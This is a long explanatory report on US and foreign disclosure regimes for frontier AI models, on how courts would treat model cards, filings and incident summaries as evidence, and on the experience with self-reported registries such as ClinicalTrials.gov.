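# What public disclosure registries for frontier AI models can verify and what they cannot

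## The public records of a frontier model and who keeps them

Frontier models are the largest general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Lawmakers in California and New York define them as models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 computing operations. The companies that build these models publish accounts of what each model is for, how they tested it and what dangers they found. They began doing so voluntarily, but the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, required some of this disclosure. The legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported in a way "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public.

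California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. Congress has not passed one. Tam's *United States*, a survey for the law firm Baker McKenzie, found in November 2026 that several bipartisan bills had yet to become law. The state laws are mostly about disclosure. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traced that emphasis to the fight over an earlier California bill, SB 1047, after which state legislators focused more on transparency and less on liability. John Bailey compares the three state laws in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, and considers mandated transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can.

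Developers write most of what is disclosed about their models. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies gain the power to verify the companies' claims. How much gets verified depends on which documents exist, who wrote them and who can access them.

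### The documents and their authors

The broadest document is the frontier AI framework, in which a company describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The California Legislature defines this as the risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from the control of its developer or user. The framework is unlikely to cover bias, privacy or everyday errors.

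Only a large frontier developer, whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, has to write a framework. It must cover ten subjects, including the capability thresholds the company watches for, its use of outside assessors, its security for model weights (the numerical parameters that training produces) and its response to incidents. The company must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days. A framework describes procedures and can satisfy the statute without including any test results.

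Test results belong in the transparency report, which covers a single model. Every frontier developer, large or small, must publish one before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. At a minimum, the report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A developer below the revenue threshold can therefore comply with a report that contains nothing about the model's dangers.

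SB 53 lets a developer include the information required in a transparency report in a larger document, so many readers will never see a document with the title "transparency report". The law names two such documents: the model card, which is the developer's own published account of a model, its tests and its limits, and the system card, which is usually a longer version. The legally required minimum may then be a few paragraphs in a very long document, with nothing to mark which statements the law required and which the company volunteered.

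An evaluation summary is the published result of a test, usually without the full test questions or the transcripts of what the model did. In California it is legally part of the transparency report, not a separate document. The developer normally writes it, even when an outside group ran the test, because the law requires disclosure of the extent of the group's involvement but not the group's own account. Others may also come to write summaries, since New York has launched a research centre at Binghamton University which, according to The Paypers, a trade news site, will evaluate advanced systems independently of the companies.

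Incident reports cover critical safety incidents, a legal category that the states define narrowly. California's form includes the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it arose from the company's internal use of a model. Developers must file reports, and members of the public may also file them, but the state has to review only the developers' reports.

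SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the developer's own staff use needs no transparency report. Large developers instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. A company may be running a more capable model internally than any it has released, and its public documents need not mention it.

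### Where each record is kept

No single office or website holds all of this. The table sets out the main regimes as they stood in early December 2026.

| Document | Where it is kept | Who may read it | Date in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: framework; transparency report or model card | The developer's own website | Anyone | January 2026 |
| California SB 53: incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | California Office of Emergency Services | State officials, who may pass incident reports to other authorities | January 2026 |
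| New York RAISE Act: framework; transparency report or model card | The developer's own website | Anyone | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act: incident reports; internal-use risk summaries | New York Department of Financial Services | State officials, who may pass incident reports to other authorities | 1 January 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act: developer's disclosure statement | New York Department of Financial Services | State officials; the public gets a list of the developers that have filed | 1 January 2027 (registration portal already open) |
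| Illinois SB 315: safety protocols and risk assessments | Published by the developer | Anyone | Start of 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315: incident reports | The state | State officials, at least | Start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act: list of general-purpose models with systemic risk | European Commission, which must publish it | Anyone | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act: entries for high-risk systems | EU database | Mostly public | Act in force since August 2024; high-risk duties start later |
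| China: algorithm filings | National algorithm registry | Officials; the lists of filings are public | Announced 2021, extended in 2022 and 2023 |
| Private incident databases | The organisations that run them | Anyone | No statute |

New York follows the same pattern as the two California rows. Documents about models go on the developer's own website, where the company must publish them "clearly and conspicuously". The California Legislature's text doesn't require the company to file a copy with the state, so anyone who wants the transparency report for every frontier model has to know who the developers are and visit each site. If a page changes, there is no official copy to compare it with. Documents about events go to the Office of Emergency Services and are exempt from the California Public Records Act, the law under which people can normally demand to see state files. Outsiders will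 instead have a yearly report from the office to the legislature and the governor, starting from 1 January 2027, with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed.

The Office of Emergency Services reviews incident reports, but SB 53 assigns no office to read transparency reports and check them against evidence. The law does forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those a developer made reasonably and in good faith. The Attorney General can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, but somebody first has to notice that a statement is false.

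Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a law firm's comparison of the two statutes, finds the frameworks and transparency reports identical in the two states. New York also keeps incident reports from the public, and its first yearly summary is not due until 2028. WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*, a local news report, says the summary will be public and will also include the office's observations on the safety of frontier models. If so, it may give readers somewhat more than totals.

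New York's main addition is a requirement that companies register. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), section 1428 of the state's General Business Law, bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the company's names and business addresses, its owners (everyone with 5 per cent or more of a private company, or 50 per cent or more of a public one) and three contact people. A company that fails to file, or fails to correct false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day.

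The listed items do not include a model name, a release date, a figure for computing power or anything else that identifies a model. This is a little odd, because a developer has to renew its statement whenever ownership of "the frontier model" changes. The office may ask for more, since the statement must contain whatever information the office requires, and Morrison Foerster reads the Act as giving it broad power to add reporting duties by rule. But subdivision 6 of section 1428 calls for a public list of "large frontier developers who have filed disclosure statements". The section withholds only the contact details, so the office seems free to publish addresses and owners as well.

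Readers will be able to use the list to see which large companies accept that they fall under the Act, and so whose websites to search for frameworks and model cards. It will not show how many frontier models a company runs or whether a model card is current, and smaller developers will be missing from it. The new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, is in charge of the list. The National Law Review reported in November 2026 that DIGIT's registration portal was already open. Companies including OpenAI and Anthropic have until 1 January to register, according to The Paypers.

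Illinois follows the same template. KPMG (2026) summarises the law as a duty to publish information about safety protocols, including risk assessments, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a policy note from a startup advocacy group, adds that Illinois will require outside audits from 2028.

The European and Chinese registers serve different purposes. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed both in September 2024, found that the EU's database of high-risk systems served mainly as a contact directory. The database covers systems by use, such as education, law enforcement or migration, so an entry may describe a product built on a frontier model but contain little information about the model itself. China's registry covers algorithms that generate new content or can sway public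 opinion. Providers file basic details and a self-assessment, and the main purpose, according to the survey, is to manage AI's effect on public opinion. The EU's separate list of models with systemic risk, meaning those capable of large-scale harm, comes closest to a public register of frontier models. A listing shows how the law classifies a model but does not show that its documentation is accurate.

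### The proposals for a registry of models

Proposals to register the models themselves predate all of the American state laws. In *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models*, Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly (2023) proposed that developers disclose each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities to a government office. They set the threshold near or slightly above GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, and wanted to make it unlawful to deploy or use an unregistered model, so that customers would ask for proof of registration. A year later, McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, proposed a more detailed design. It would require eleven kinds of information, including parameter count, computing power, the amount and provenance of training data, architecture, hardware, security standards, the method and results of evaluations, and monitoring after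 release. Developers would register before deployment, confirm or correct each entry twice a year, and pay fines set as a share of turnover if they did not comply. Neither proposed registry would be public. Hadfield and colleagues contrasted theirs with the draft EU law because the EU's database would be open, and McKernon and colleagues wanted theirs "pragmatically confidential and secure". Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, worked on both proposals and on *Trust but Verify*, and has since joined Anthropic.

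Both proposals would have given officials a structured technical file on every model, in one place, and given the public little to read. The states enacted nearly the reverse. In California, the public can read a good deal, but the developer writes all of it and posts it on its own website, and officials do not routinely receive a technical file. New York has kept one element of the 2023 plan, the ban on operating without registration, but it applies only to the developer. Section 1428 does not require a business that buys access to a model to check that the developer has registered.

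### Four questions to put to any record

Readers of these documents have to do some of the checking that no office does. Suppose a model card contains this sentence, which is typical of what SB 53 calls for: "Before release, an outside firm tested the model on cyberattack tasks and found that it stayed below our threshold for catastrophic risk."

The first question is whether a record is authentic, meaning that the developer issued it on the date claimed and nobody has changed it since. A company could, for example, add a sentence to a model card a month after launch, in response to criticism. The official PDF of SB 53 ends with an attestation by California's Legislative Counsel that nobody has altered the document since its release. The law requires nothing similar for model cards.

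Identity is the match between the record and the model people use. "The model" in the sentence may be a checkpoint, a version saved during training, that the developer kept training after the firm finished its work. The developer may also have updated the product since the card came out. A new report is due only for a "substantially modified" version, and the developer explains in its own framework how it decides whether a change is large enough.

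Accuracy is whether the statement is true. The firm may have written something more guarded than "stayed below", or it may have supplied raw scores from which the developer drew the conclusion. Even a faithfully reported result can come from a poor test. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that sets the model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. A model that fails a task on one try may complete it within twenty.

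That leaves completeness, meaning whether the developer has left out anything that would change the reader's judgement. The sentence does not give how long the firm had, or what it asked for and did not get. A developer may lawfully redact some material and may never mention other tests. If the same firm ran a second set of tasks on which the model crossed the threshold, and the card omits it, the sentence about the first set is still genuine, about the right model, and true.

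## What a copy of a public record proves in court

Courts treat what a document says and whether it is true as separate questions. A certified copy is one that the official keeper of the record has attested to be correct, and it normally proves only what the record says. Most readers of a model card will never take it to court, but they can still make the mistake these rules exist to prevent, which is to believe everything in a document because it has an official stamp.

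### Proving what a document says

In US federal courts, a party that wants to prove what a document says must generally produce the original. This requirement, Rule 1002 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, is known as the best evidence rule. It would work badly for public records, because a clerk would have to send the original out of the office for every lawsuit. *Understanding Evidence*, a legal treatise from Carolina Academic Press, describes Rule 1005 as a trade in which parties need not produce the original of a public record but must normally use a particularly reliable kind of copy.

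Rule 1005 covers official records and any document "recorded or filed in a public office as authorized by law". A party may prove the content of either with a copy if the custodian has certified it as correct, or if a witness who has compared it with the original testifies that it is correct. The party may use other evidence, such as an ordinary photocopy, only if it cannot obtain such a copy with reasonable diligence. The document must also be "otherwise admissible", so a court can still exclude a correct copy if another rule bars the document.

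The same reasoning extends to electronic files. *Admissibility in Federal Court of Electronic Copies of Personnel Records* (2008), an opinion from the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, addressed the federal personnel office's plan to scan its paper files and destroy the originals after a year. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded that certified printouts of the scans should generally qualify under Rule 1005, but it could not promise that courts would admit every one. It also thought a party was unlikely to get such a record admitted under the looser rules for duplicates, because Rule 1005 displaces them. An office that takes filings through an online portal can therefore presumably certify a printout, and a screenshot of the same filing is a poor substitute.

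The party must also show that the copy is authentic. Indiana University's *Rule 901. Authenticating or Identifying Evidence*, which reprints the rules on authentication and originals, gives the general standard as evidence sufficient to support a finding that the item is what the party claims it is. Meeting that standard often requires a live witness, but Rule 902(4) removes that need if the custodian, or someone else authorized to do so, has certified the copy. The same certificate therefore proves both the copy's wording under Rule 1005 and its authenticity under Rule 902(4).

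A court can exclude a public record that nobody has authenticated. The New York Appellate Digest (2021) reports a case in which a defendant used records from city agencies to argue that it had not created the dip in a road where the plaintiff said he fell. The appeal court accepted that the records might have qualified as public documents under New York law, but excluded them because they had not been authenticated.

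A government office can certify only what it holds, so it cannot certify a transparency report that exists only on the developer's website. *Understanding Evidence* notes that a document is not a public record just because an agency keeps it in a working file. A model card that a state employee downloaded and saved would probably not qualify, because nobody filed it under any law.

### Why courts believe officials

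The hearsay rules govern whether a party can use a record to prove that its contents are true. Rule 801(c) defines hearsay as a statement made outside the current hearing that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts generally exclude hearsay because the person who made the statement is not in court to testify under oath and be cross-examined, according to the drafting committee's notes in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Article VIII. Hearsay* (2013). The ban does not apply when a party offers a statement only to show that someone made it, because its truth is then not at issue.

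Public records are one of the exceptions. In the text of the rules that the U.S. House of Representatives publishes, Rule 803(8) covers a record or statement of a public office that sets out one of the following:

- the office's own activities
- a matter that someone observed while under a legal duty to report it, except what law-enforcement staff observed, if the case is criminal
- factual findings from a legally authorised investigation, in a civil case or against the government in a criminal one

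The court presumes that all of these records are trustworthy. The opponent can keep one out of evidence, but has the burden of showing that the source of the information, or some other circumstance, makes it unreliable. If the judge admits the record, that means only that the court may consider it, and a jury can still disbelieve it.

The drafting committee justified this favourable treatment on the grounds that officials can be assumed to do their duty properly and are unlikely to remember the details without the record. A clerk who registers thousands of documents a year could add little by testifying. Canadian courts have reasoned similarly. Alexi's *The reason for the public documents rule* quotes Justice Rand in *Finestone v. The Queen* (1953), who relied on convenience and on the trustworthiness that comes from the official's duty.

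John Henry Wigmore, whose 1904 treatise shaped American evidence law, also argued that when the public can inspect a record, people affected by an error are likely to find it and have it corrected, and that an official who knows this will take more care. His argument holds only if somebody competent inspects the record and can tell that an entry is wrong.

Public access matters more under the older English rule. In *Sturla v Freccia* (1880), the House of Lords refused to accept a report by a committee of the Genoese government as proof of a man's age. Lord Blackburn explained that a public document, under the rule, is one made for the public to use and refer to. The Genoese committee had been advising its own government. England has since largely abolished the hearsay rule in civil cases, but it is still useful to apply Blackburn's test to a register by asking whether the official wrote it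 for the public to consult.

Under American law, a public record need not be open to the public. vLex's *Public Records* points out that the word "public" in Rule 803(8) means governmental. If California's Office of Emergency Services reviews a critical safety incident and writes an internal memo about it, the memo could qualify as a public record in federal court even though no outsider has seen it. The memo would fail Blackburn's test, and Wigmore's argument would give no reason to believe it. The office's yearly summary for the legislature and the governor comes much closer to satisfying both.

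State courts have their own versions of the exception, and some give official papers extra weight. New York Courts' *Public Records* explains that, under section 4520 of the state's civil practice law, certain official documents are "prima facie evidence of the facts stated", which means they are enough to prove those facts unless the other side produces contrary evidence. A public officer must have made the document in the course of official duty, as a certificate or affidavit, and a specific provision of law must require or authorise it. A company's filing does not qualify because a public officer did not make it.

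### A private statement in a public office

All these reasons for belief depend on whose knowledge the record contains. A police officer has a duty to record an accident accurately, but a bystander who describes it to the officer has no such duty. The bystander's account may be wrong even if the officer copied it into the report perfectly. The drafting committee's notes describe this as a broken link and cite *Johnson v. Lutz*, a 1930 New York decision that excluded such a report.

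New York's courts still apply the principle. In July 2026, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2026), an appeal court upheld the exclusion of a state police report that described a defendant as "highly intoxicated" on the night of a shooting. The defendant wanted his expert to base testimony on the report. But the lieutenant who wrote it had not seen him that night, and the defence could not show that whoever supplied the description had a duty to report it.

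When one out-of-court statement contains another, Federal Rule 805 requires each to come within its own hearsay exception. A company's filing with a state office involves at least two statements. The office's record that it received a document from the company on a certain day describes the office's own activity, so Rule 803(8) covers it. What the company wrote in the document is a separate statement by a private party, and filing it does not make it an official's observation.

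SB 53 and the RAISE Act oblige developers to report critical safety incidents, but the wording of Rule 803 makes it hard to argue that this legal duty puts a developer's report on the same footing as an official's. Rule 803(8) applies to the records "of a public office". Where the drafters wanted to accept private people's reports to the government, they wrote a separate exception. Rule 803(9), for example, admits records of births, deaths and marriages that someone reported under a legal duty, and Rules 803(14) and (15) do something similar for documents that affect interests in property. Rule 803 has no such exception for technology companies reporting on their own products.

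A legal duty to report may also help a company get its own report admitted as evidence. Rule 803(6) makes a hearsay exception for the regular records of a business, and the committee's notes mention decisions that accepted accident reports partly because a statute required them. Those courts reasoned that the company had written the report to satisfy the statute, not to win the lawsuit that followed. The same reasoning might apply to a developer's incident report, but the report would still have to meet all the other conditions for a business record.

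The Indian Evidence Act of 1872 counted "public records kept of private documents" among public documents, and the Bharatiya Sakshya Adhiniyam, the 2023 statute that replaced it, keeps the category. The usual example is a private deed that a registrar has copied into an official book. A certified copy from the book can prove what the deed says, but Indian courts have generally required other evidence that its contents are true. The American rules reach a similar result without naming such a category. Rule 1005 treats a filed private document like an official record when a party wants to prove what it says, but Rule 803(8) does not when a party wants to prove that it is true.

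The closest American parallel to an AI developer's disclosures is probably the securities filing. Companies write these filings themselves, a federal agency receives and publishes them, and investors sue when the filings are misleading. Courts often take judicial notice of such filings, which means accepting a fact without formal proof because nobody could reasonably dispute it. In *Khoja v. Orexigen Therapeutics*, Judge Tashima (2018) explained how little judicial notice may establish. Investors had sued Orexigen, a drug company, over its statements about a heart-safety trial of an obesity drug. The company asked the trial court to take notice of many documents, and the court relied partly on them when it dismissed the case.

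The appeal court examined three of the noticed documents separately. The first was the transcript of a call with investors, which Orexigen had submitted to the Securities and Exchange Commission. A court could in theory notice that the call took place, but it could not use the transcript to settle what investors had learned about the clinical trial, because an executive had said both that continuing the trial unchanged was "not an option" and that it was "ongoing". The second was a report by the European Medicines Agency. It showed that the agency knew of the trial's early results by December 2014, but not whether they had come from Orexigen or its Irish affiliate, and Orexigen's defence depended on that. The third, a patent application, caused no difficulty. The lower court had noticed its filing date, which neither side disputed.

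Tashima also worried that a looser approach would favour the company, which holds most of the evidence at the start of a case. If it can attach its own documents and have the judge treat them as true, investors may lose before they can demand other evidence. An AI developer would be in the same position. If it cited favourable test results in its model card to get a claim dismissed, a judge following *Khoja* might accept that the developer published the card on a particular day, but could not treat disputed results as established. A related doctrine protects the developer from selective quotation. If the claim relies heavily on the card, the judge may read the whole card, including passages that hurt the claim, but may not simply assume those passages are true where they contradict facts properly set out in the complaint.

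### The developer's own words

Under Rule 801(d)(2), however, a party's own statement is not hearsay if an opponent offers it against that party. This includes statements by employees about matters within their jobs, by people the party authorised to speak, and by others whose statements the party has adopted as true. A published model card is the developer's own statement on almost any reading, so the rule should apply when the other side offers the card against the developer.

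According to the committee's notes, a party's own statements are admissible against it as a result of the adversary system, and "no guarantee of trustworthiness is required". A company has little basis for objecting that it could not cross-examine the source of its own statement. The statement also doesn't need to have been damaging when the company made it. The rule-makers stopped using the word "admissions" in 2011 because a statement can qualify even if it admitted nothing. A favorable sentence in a model card about a test that the model passed can therefore be used as evidence against the developer, though the developer may still explain or contradict it.

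Two recent amendments to Rule 801 do not change this. Since December 2024 the rule has also covered a party whose liability derives directly from the person who made the statement, so a developer's model cards may well be usable as evidence against a firm that takes over its liabilities. The U.S. Supreme Court (2026) amended the rule again, effective 1 December 2026, but changed only how it treats a testifying witness's earlier inconsistent statements.

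A developer that offers its own card to prove that the model was safe cannot use Rule 801(d)(2), which covers only statements offered against the party that made them. Notes on hearsay from Indiana University give the example of a landlord's record of damage. The tenant can use the record against the landlord straight away, but the landlord must show that it qualifies as a business record before using it against the tenant.

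Under Federal Rule of Evidence 803(6), a court can admit a business record to prove that its contents are true. Someone with knowledge must have made the record, or supplied the information for it, at or near the time of the event. The business must have kept the record in the course of a regular activity and must make such records as a regular practice. A custodian or other qualified witness must establish all this, in person or by certificate. The opponent may then try to show that the source or the method of preparation was untrustworthy. Records of opinions and test results can qualify.

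A developer that publishes a card with every model could make a respectable case for admitting a card as a business record. The committee's notes say that courts have not traditionally excluded business records for being self-serving, and quote a judge's remark that otherwise hardly "a grocer's account book" would be admitted. But in *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of a train driver's accident report that his railway wanted to use in its own defence, because the report served litigation rather than the running of trains. The notes also describe two decisions about doctors' reports on injured people. One court excluded a report offered by the side that had commissioned it, and the other admitted a report offered against the side that had commissioned it.

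A model card is further from routine bookkeeping than any of these, because the developer selects results from months of testing and writes for customers, regulators and journalists. The automatic logs of the tests would be a better business record, though the developer would then have to let the other side examine them. If an outside firm ran the test, its findings are another layer of hearsay, and the developer's routine record-keeping does not show that they are reliable.

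Indiana University notes that an employee handbook setting out a grievance procedure is not hearsay, because it doesn't describe an event. The same is true of much of a frontier AI framework. A court could fairly easily admit those parts as evidence of what the developer undertook to do, but would need other evidence to find that the developer did it.

### Three papers in one lawsuit

Imagine a New York hospital sues a large frontier developer in federal court in 2028. Software built on the developer's model has copied patient records without authorisation, and the hospital claims the developer misled its customers about the model's hacking abilities. The hospital's lawyer has a printout of the model card from the developer's website, a certified copy of the disclosure statement the developer filed in New York, and a state office's annual summary of incidents.

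The card contains the sentence quoted earlier, that an outside firm tested the model on cyberattack tasks and found it stayed below the developer's threshold for catastrophic risk. No public office can certify the printout. But Rule 1001(d) treats any accurate printout of electronic material as an original, so the hospital only has to prove that the printout matches the page as it appeared. The employee who printed it can testify to the web address and the date, and the page's design and contents may support that testimony. If the developer has confirmed the wording in a written statement or under questioning before trial, Rule 1007 lets the hospital rely on that confirmation instead. A serious dispute about the wording on a particular day would call for an archived copy or a technical record, such as a hash or signed log, that shows whether the text has changed.

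Once the court has admitted the printout, it proves that the developer made the claim. The hearsay rule doesn't exclude it, because the hospital is offering the sentence to show that the developer said it, not that it was true. To prove the sentence was false, the hospital needs the outside firm's report, the test logs or a witness who was there. If the developer offers the same printout to show that the model stayed below the threshold, it needs one hearsay exception for its own statement and another for the firm's finding.

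Of the three papers, the disclosure statement has the least to do with the dispute. Section 1428 requires the developer to file it, so Rule 1005 applies, and the certificate proves that the copy is genuine and what the statement says. Getting a copy may take a records request or a subpoena, since the New York State Senate's text gives the public only a list of filers. The copy would show that the developer named certain owners and addresses. The hospital could also use it against the developer if the developer denied being large enough for the RAISE Act to cover it, although the developer might answer that it filed out of caution.

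A certified copy would not prove that the list of owners is correct. Section 1428 does not itself require the developer to swear to the statement or the office to check it. If the hospital wanted to show that an investor owned 10 per cent of the company and the investor denied it, the hospital would need share records or a witness, because the filing is the developer's statement and not the investor's. The hospital should also check the statement's date, because a developer must renew its statement at least every two years and a copy can be validly certified even if the statement has expired.

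The office could give stronger evidence that a statement was never filed. Rule 803(10) allows a certificate that a diligent search failed to find a record to be used as proof that none exists. If the developer had never registered, such a certificate would be strong evidence of that, since the office would be describing a search of its own files. A test's absence from a model card is weak evidence that nobody ran it, unless the developer lists every test it runs. Under Rule 803(7), an omission from a business record can show that something did not happen only if the business regularly recorded matters of that kind.

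The annual summary is a publication by a public authority, so Rule 902(5) treats it as authentic without a certificate. Suppose it says that the office reviewed 14 critical safety incident reports during the year. Rule 803(8) would admit that statement as an account of the office's activities, and it would be good evidence that the office reviewed 14 reports. It would not by itself show that 14 incidents took place as described, because the descriptions came from the developers. If officials had investigated an incident themselves, their findings could be admitted as evidence of what happened, subject to the trustworthiness test. In applying that test, judges would consider how promptly and expertly the officials had worked, whether they had held a hearing, and whether they had any reason to be biased.

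A state court could be stricter. Daily Journal's *Official records hearsay exception* explains that in California a public employee must have made the writing within the scope of the job, to record an act, condition or event. Section 1280 of the state's Evidence Code also requires that the employee made it at or near the time of that act, condition or event. A yearly total might meet this timing requirement as a record of the office's own reviews, but hardly as a record of an incident eleven months earlier.

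The hospital may also be unable to tell whether any of the 14 reports concerned this developer, because the summary is likely to be anonymous and aggregated. Rule 1006 lets a party prove the contents of voluminous records with a summary, but only if the other side can examine the originals, and here the originals are confidential. The hospital needs the developer's own incident report. If it can get a copy from the developer before trial, it can use the report against the developer under Rule 801(d)(2) without certification from the state office.

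## Whether public inspection corrects self-reported records

Wigmore argued that the public will find and correct errors in an open record, but he was writing about records kept by officials. Companies write most of the public information about frontier models, so older registers in which regulated parties fill in their own entries are a fairer test. Researchers have studied two American examples: ClinicalTrials.gov, where companies and universities register experiments on patients, and the Toxics Release Inventory, where factories report the chemicals they release. Public access made gaps and errors in both easier to find, but they often went uncorrected. The clearest improvement came when trial researchers had to state what they would measure before they had any results.

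### Late and missing trial results

A 2007 US federal law requires the sponsors of many clinical trials (the companies, universities or agencies in charge) to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within one year of finishing data collection on the main outcome. For a decade, it was unclear exactly which trials the law covered. A rule that took effect in 2017 settled this by tying coverage to particular fields in the registry. Under the same rule, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could fine a sponsor about $10,000 a day for each overdue trial.

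The first results under the rule were due in January 2018. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry as it stood on 16 September 2019. Of its 316,342 trials, 4,209 had results due. Sponsors had reported 1,722 of those on time (40.9 per cent) and 964 late, and had not reported the other 1,523. The share reported on time had been flat since July 2018.

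After adjusting for other differences between the trials, industry sponsors had about three times the odds of reporting on time compared with universities and other non-government sponsors. US government agencies had the worst record, with 31.4 per cent of trials reported on time. Sponsors with the most registered trials had about 12 times the odds of reporting on time compared with those with the fewest, which suggests that poor administration caused much of the failure. But industry sponsors were more likely than the others to leave an overdue trial unreported.

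Results missing from a registry may still be published elsewhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials that ended between 2014 and 2017. Of these, 46 per cent had summary results in the registry and 69 per cent had a published article, so at least 23 per cent had an article but no registry results.

The FDA (2026) said that companies and researchers often fail to disclose negative results, and that 29.6 per cent of the trials highly likely to be legally required to report results had none in the registry. On 30 March 2026 it sent reminders to more than 2,200 sponsors and researchers, covering more than 3,000 trials. The agency did not estimate how many of the missing results were negative. In 2019, 36 per cent were missing, but the two counts may not cover the same kinds of trial, so the lower figure does not prove that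 reporting has improved.

DeVito and colleagues found no public record of any fine or other enforcement under the rule. They estimated that with strict enforcement, the FDA could have collected more than $4 billion by September 2019. An FDA analyst had told them the year before that the agency aimed for voluntary compliance. The agency has since sent formal notices of noncompliance, starting in April 2021. Its public list, *Notices of Noncompliance and Civil Money Penalty Actions*, showed eight notices and no penalties in July 2026. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reported two more letters, sent in October.

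These notices seem to work when the FDA sends them. UAEM, a campaign group, calls them highly successful in bringing about compliance, and the FDA lists a response letter for every notice dated before 2026. But eight notices are very few beside the 3,000 trials in the March mailing. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much academic research, has been more active. One of its offices has sent more than 300 letters about possible breaches. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies*, a survey of academic centres, reports that federal auditors concluded in August 2022 that the NIH had not ensured that all the trials it funded met the reporting rules.

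Sponsors reported results late despite public inspection. DeVito and his co-authors built a public tracker that lists each overdue trial and ranks the sponsors. On the tracker's current page, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, the Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science says it does this because the FDA does not track compliance publicly. The tracker was already live in 2018, but the share of results reported on time did not rise over the following year. A year is a short period, and nobody knows what sponsors would have done without the tracker, but exposure evidently did not correct reporting quickly.

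Earlier research cited by DeVito and colleagues found that the results sponsors post on registries are generally of high quality and in many respects more complete than journal articles. DeVito and colleagues did not assess quality themselves, and the main weakness they documented was missing results.

### Naming the outcome in advance

Public registration may have had a larger effect before a trial begins than after it ends. Researchers who register in advance must name a primary outcome, the measure by which they will judge the treatment. Without that commitment, they can measure many things and present the one that came out best.

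Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of appearing to help on any one measure. If a team tracks ten unrelated measures, the chance that at least one shows an apparent benefit is about 22 per cent (1 − 0.975¹⁰). If only one does, and readers see only that one, they can't tell that the other nine failed.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines the effect of registration in heart research, using 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 per cent) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onward, only 2 (8 per cent) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publishing the results, but none of the earlier ones.

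This is the strongest evidence that a public register can change what researchers claim, partly because Kaplan and Irvin also checked the later trials for effects on other measures. In 12 of those 25 trials, the treatment had a significant positive effect on another cardiovascular measure. Under earlier reporting practices, those teams might have presented that measure as their main finding, and the share of positive trials might have looked much as it did before 2000.

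Kaplan and Irvin also considered rival explanations. Tougher comparison treatments are an unlikely one, because the trials used placebos about as often in both periods (60 per cent before and 64 per cent after). Industry funding would normally push results the other way. Better routine care is harder to rule out, because a new treatment has less room to help patients who are already doing well. The institute had also become much more involved in running its trials. Because registration coincided with the year 2000 in this sample, the data cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changed around then, and Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show cause.

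A larger study avoids part of that problem by comparing trials from the same registry. The preprint *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials* (Decker and Ottaviani, 2023) covers 4,810 drug trials from ClinicalTrials.gov, with 10,120 results on primary outcomes. It counts a trial as preregistered if the sponsor registered it on or before its start date. The law allows another 21 days.

Decker and Ottaviani looked for an excess of results that only just passed the test for statistical significance. A result usually passes if its p-value is below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5 per cent of the time if the treatments were equally good. They converted each p-value into a score, z = −Φ⁻¹(p/2), where Φ is the cumulative distribution of the standard normal curve. A higher z means stronger evidence, and p = 0.05 corresponds to z = 1.96. Honest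 reporting should produce about as many results just above 1.96 as just below it.

The number of results jumped at the threshold in trials registered late, but not in preregistered trials. There was also no jump for secondary outcomes, which matter less to a drug's success and give researchers less reason to manipulate them. The difference between late-registered and preregistered trials remained in comparisons of trials by the same sponsor, and after accounting for safeguards such as independent monitoring committees. This is not proof either, because sponsors could still choose which trials to register early.

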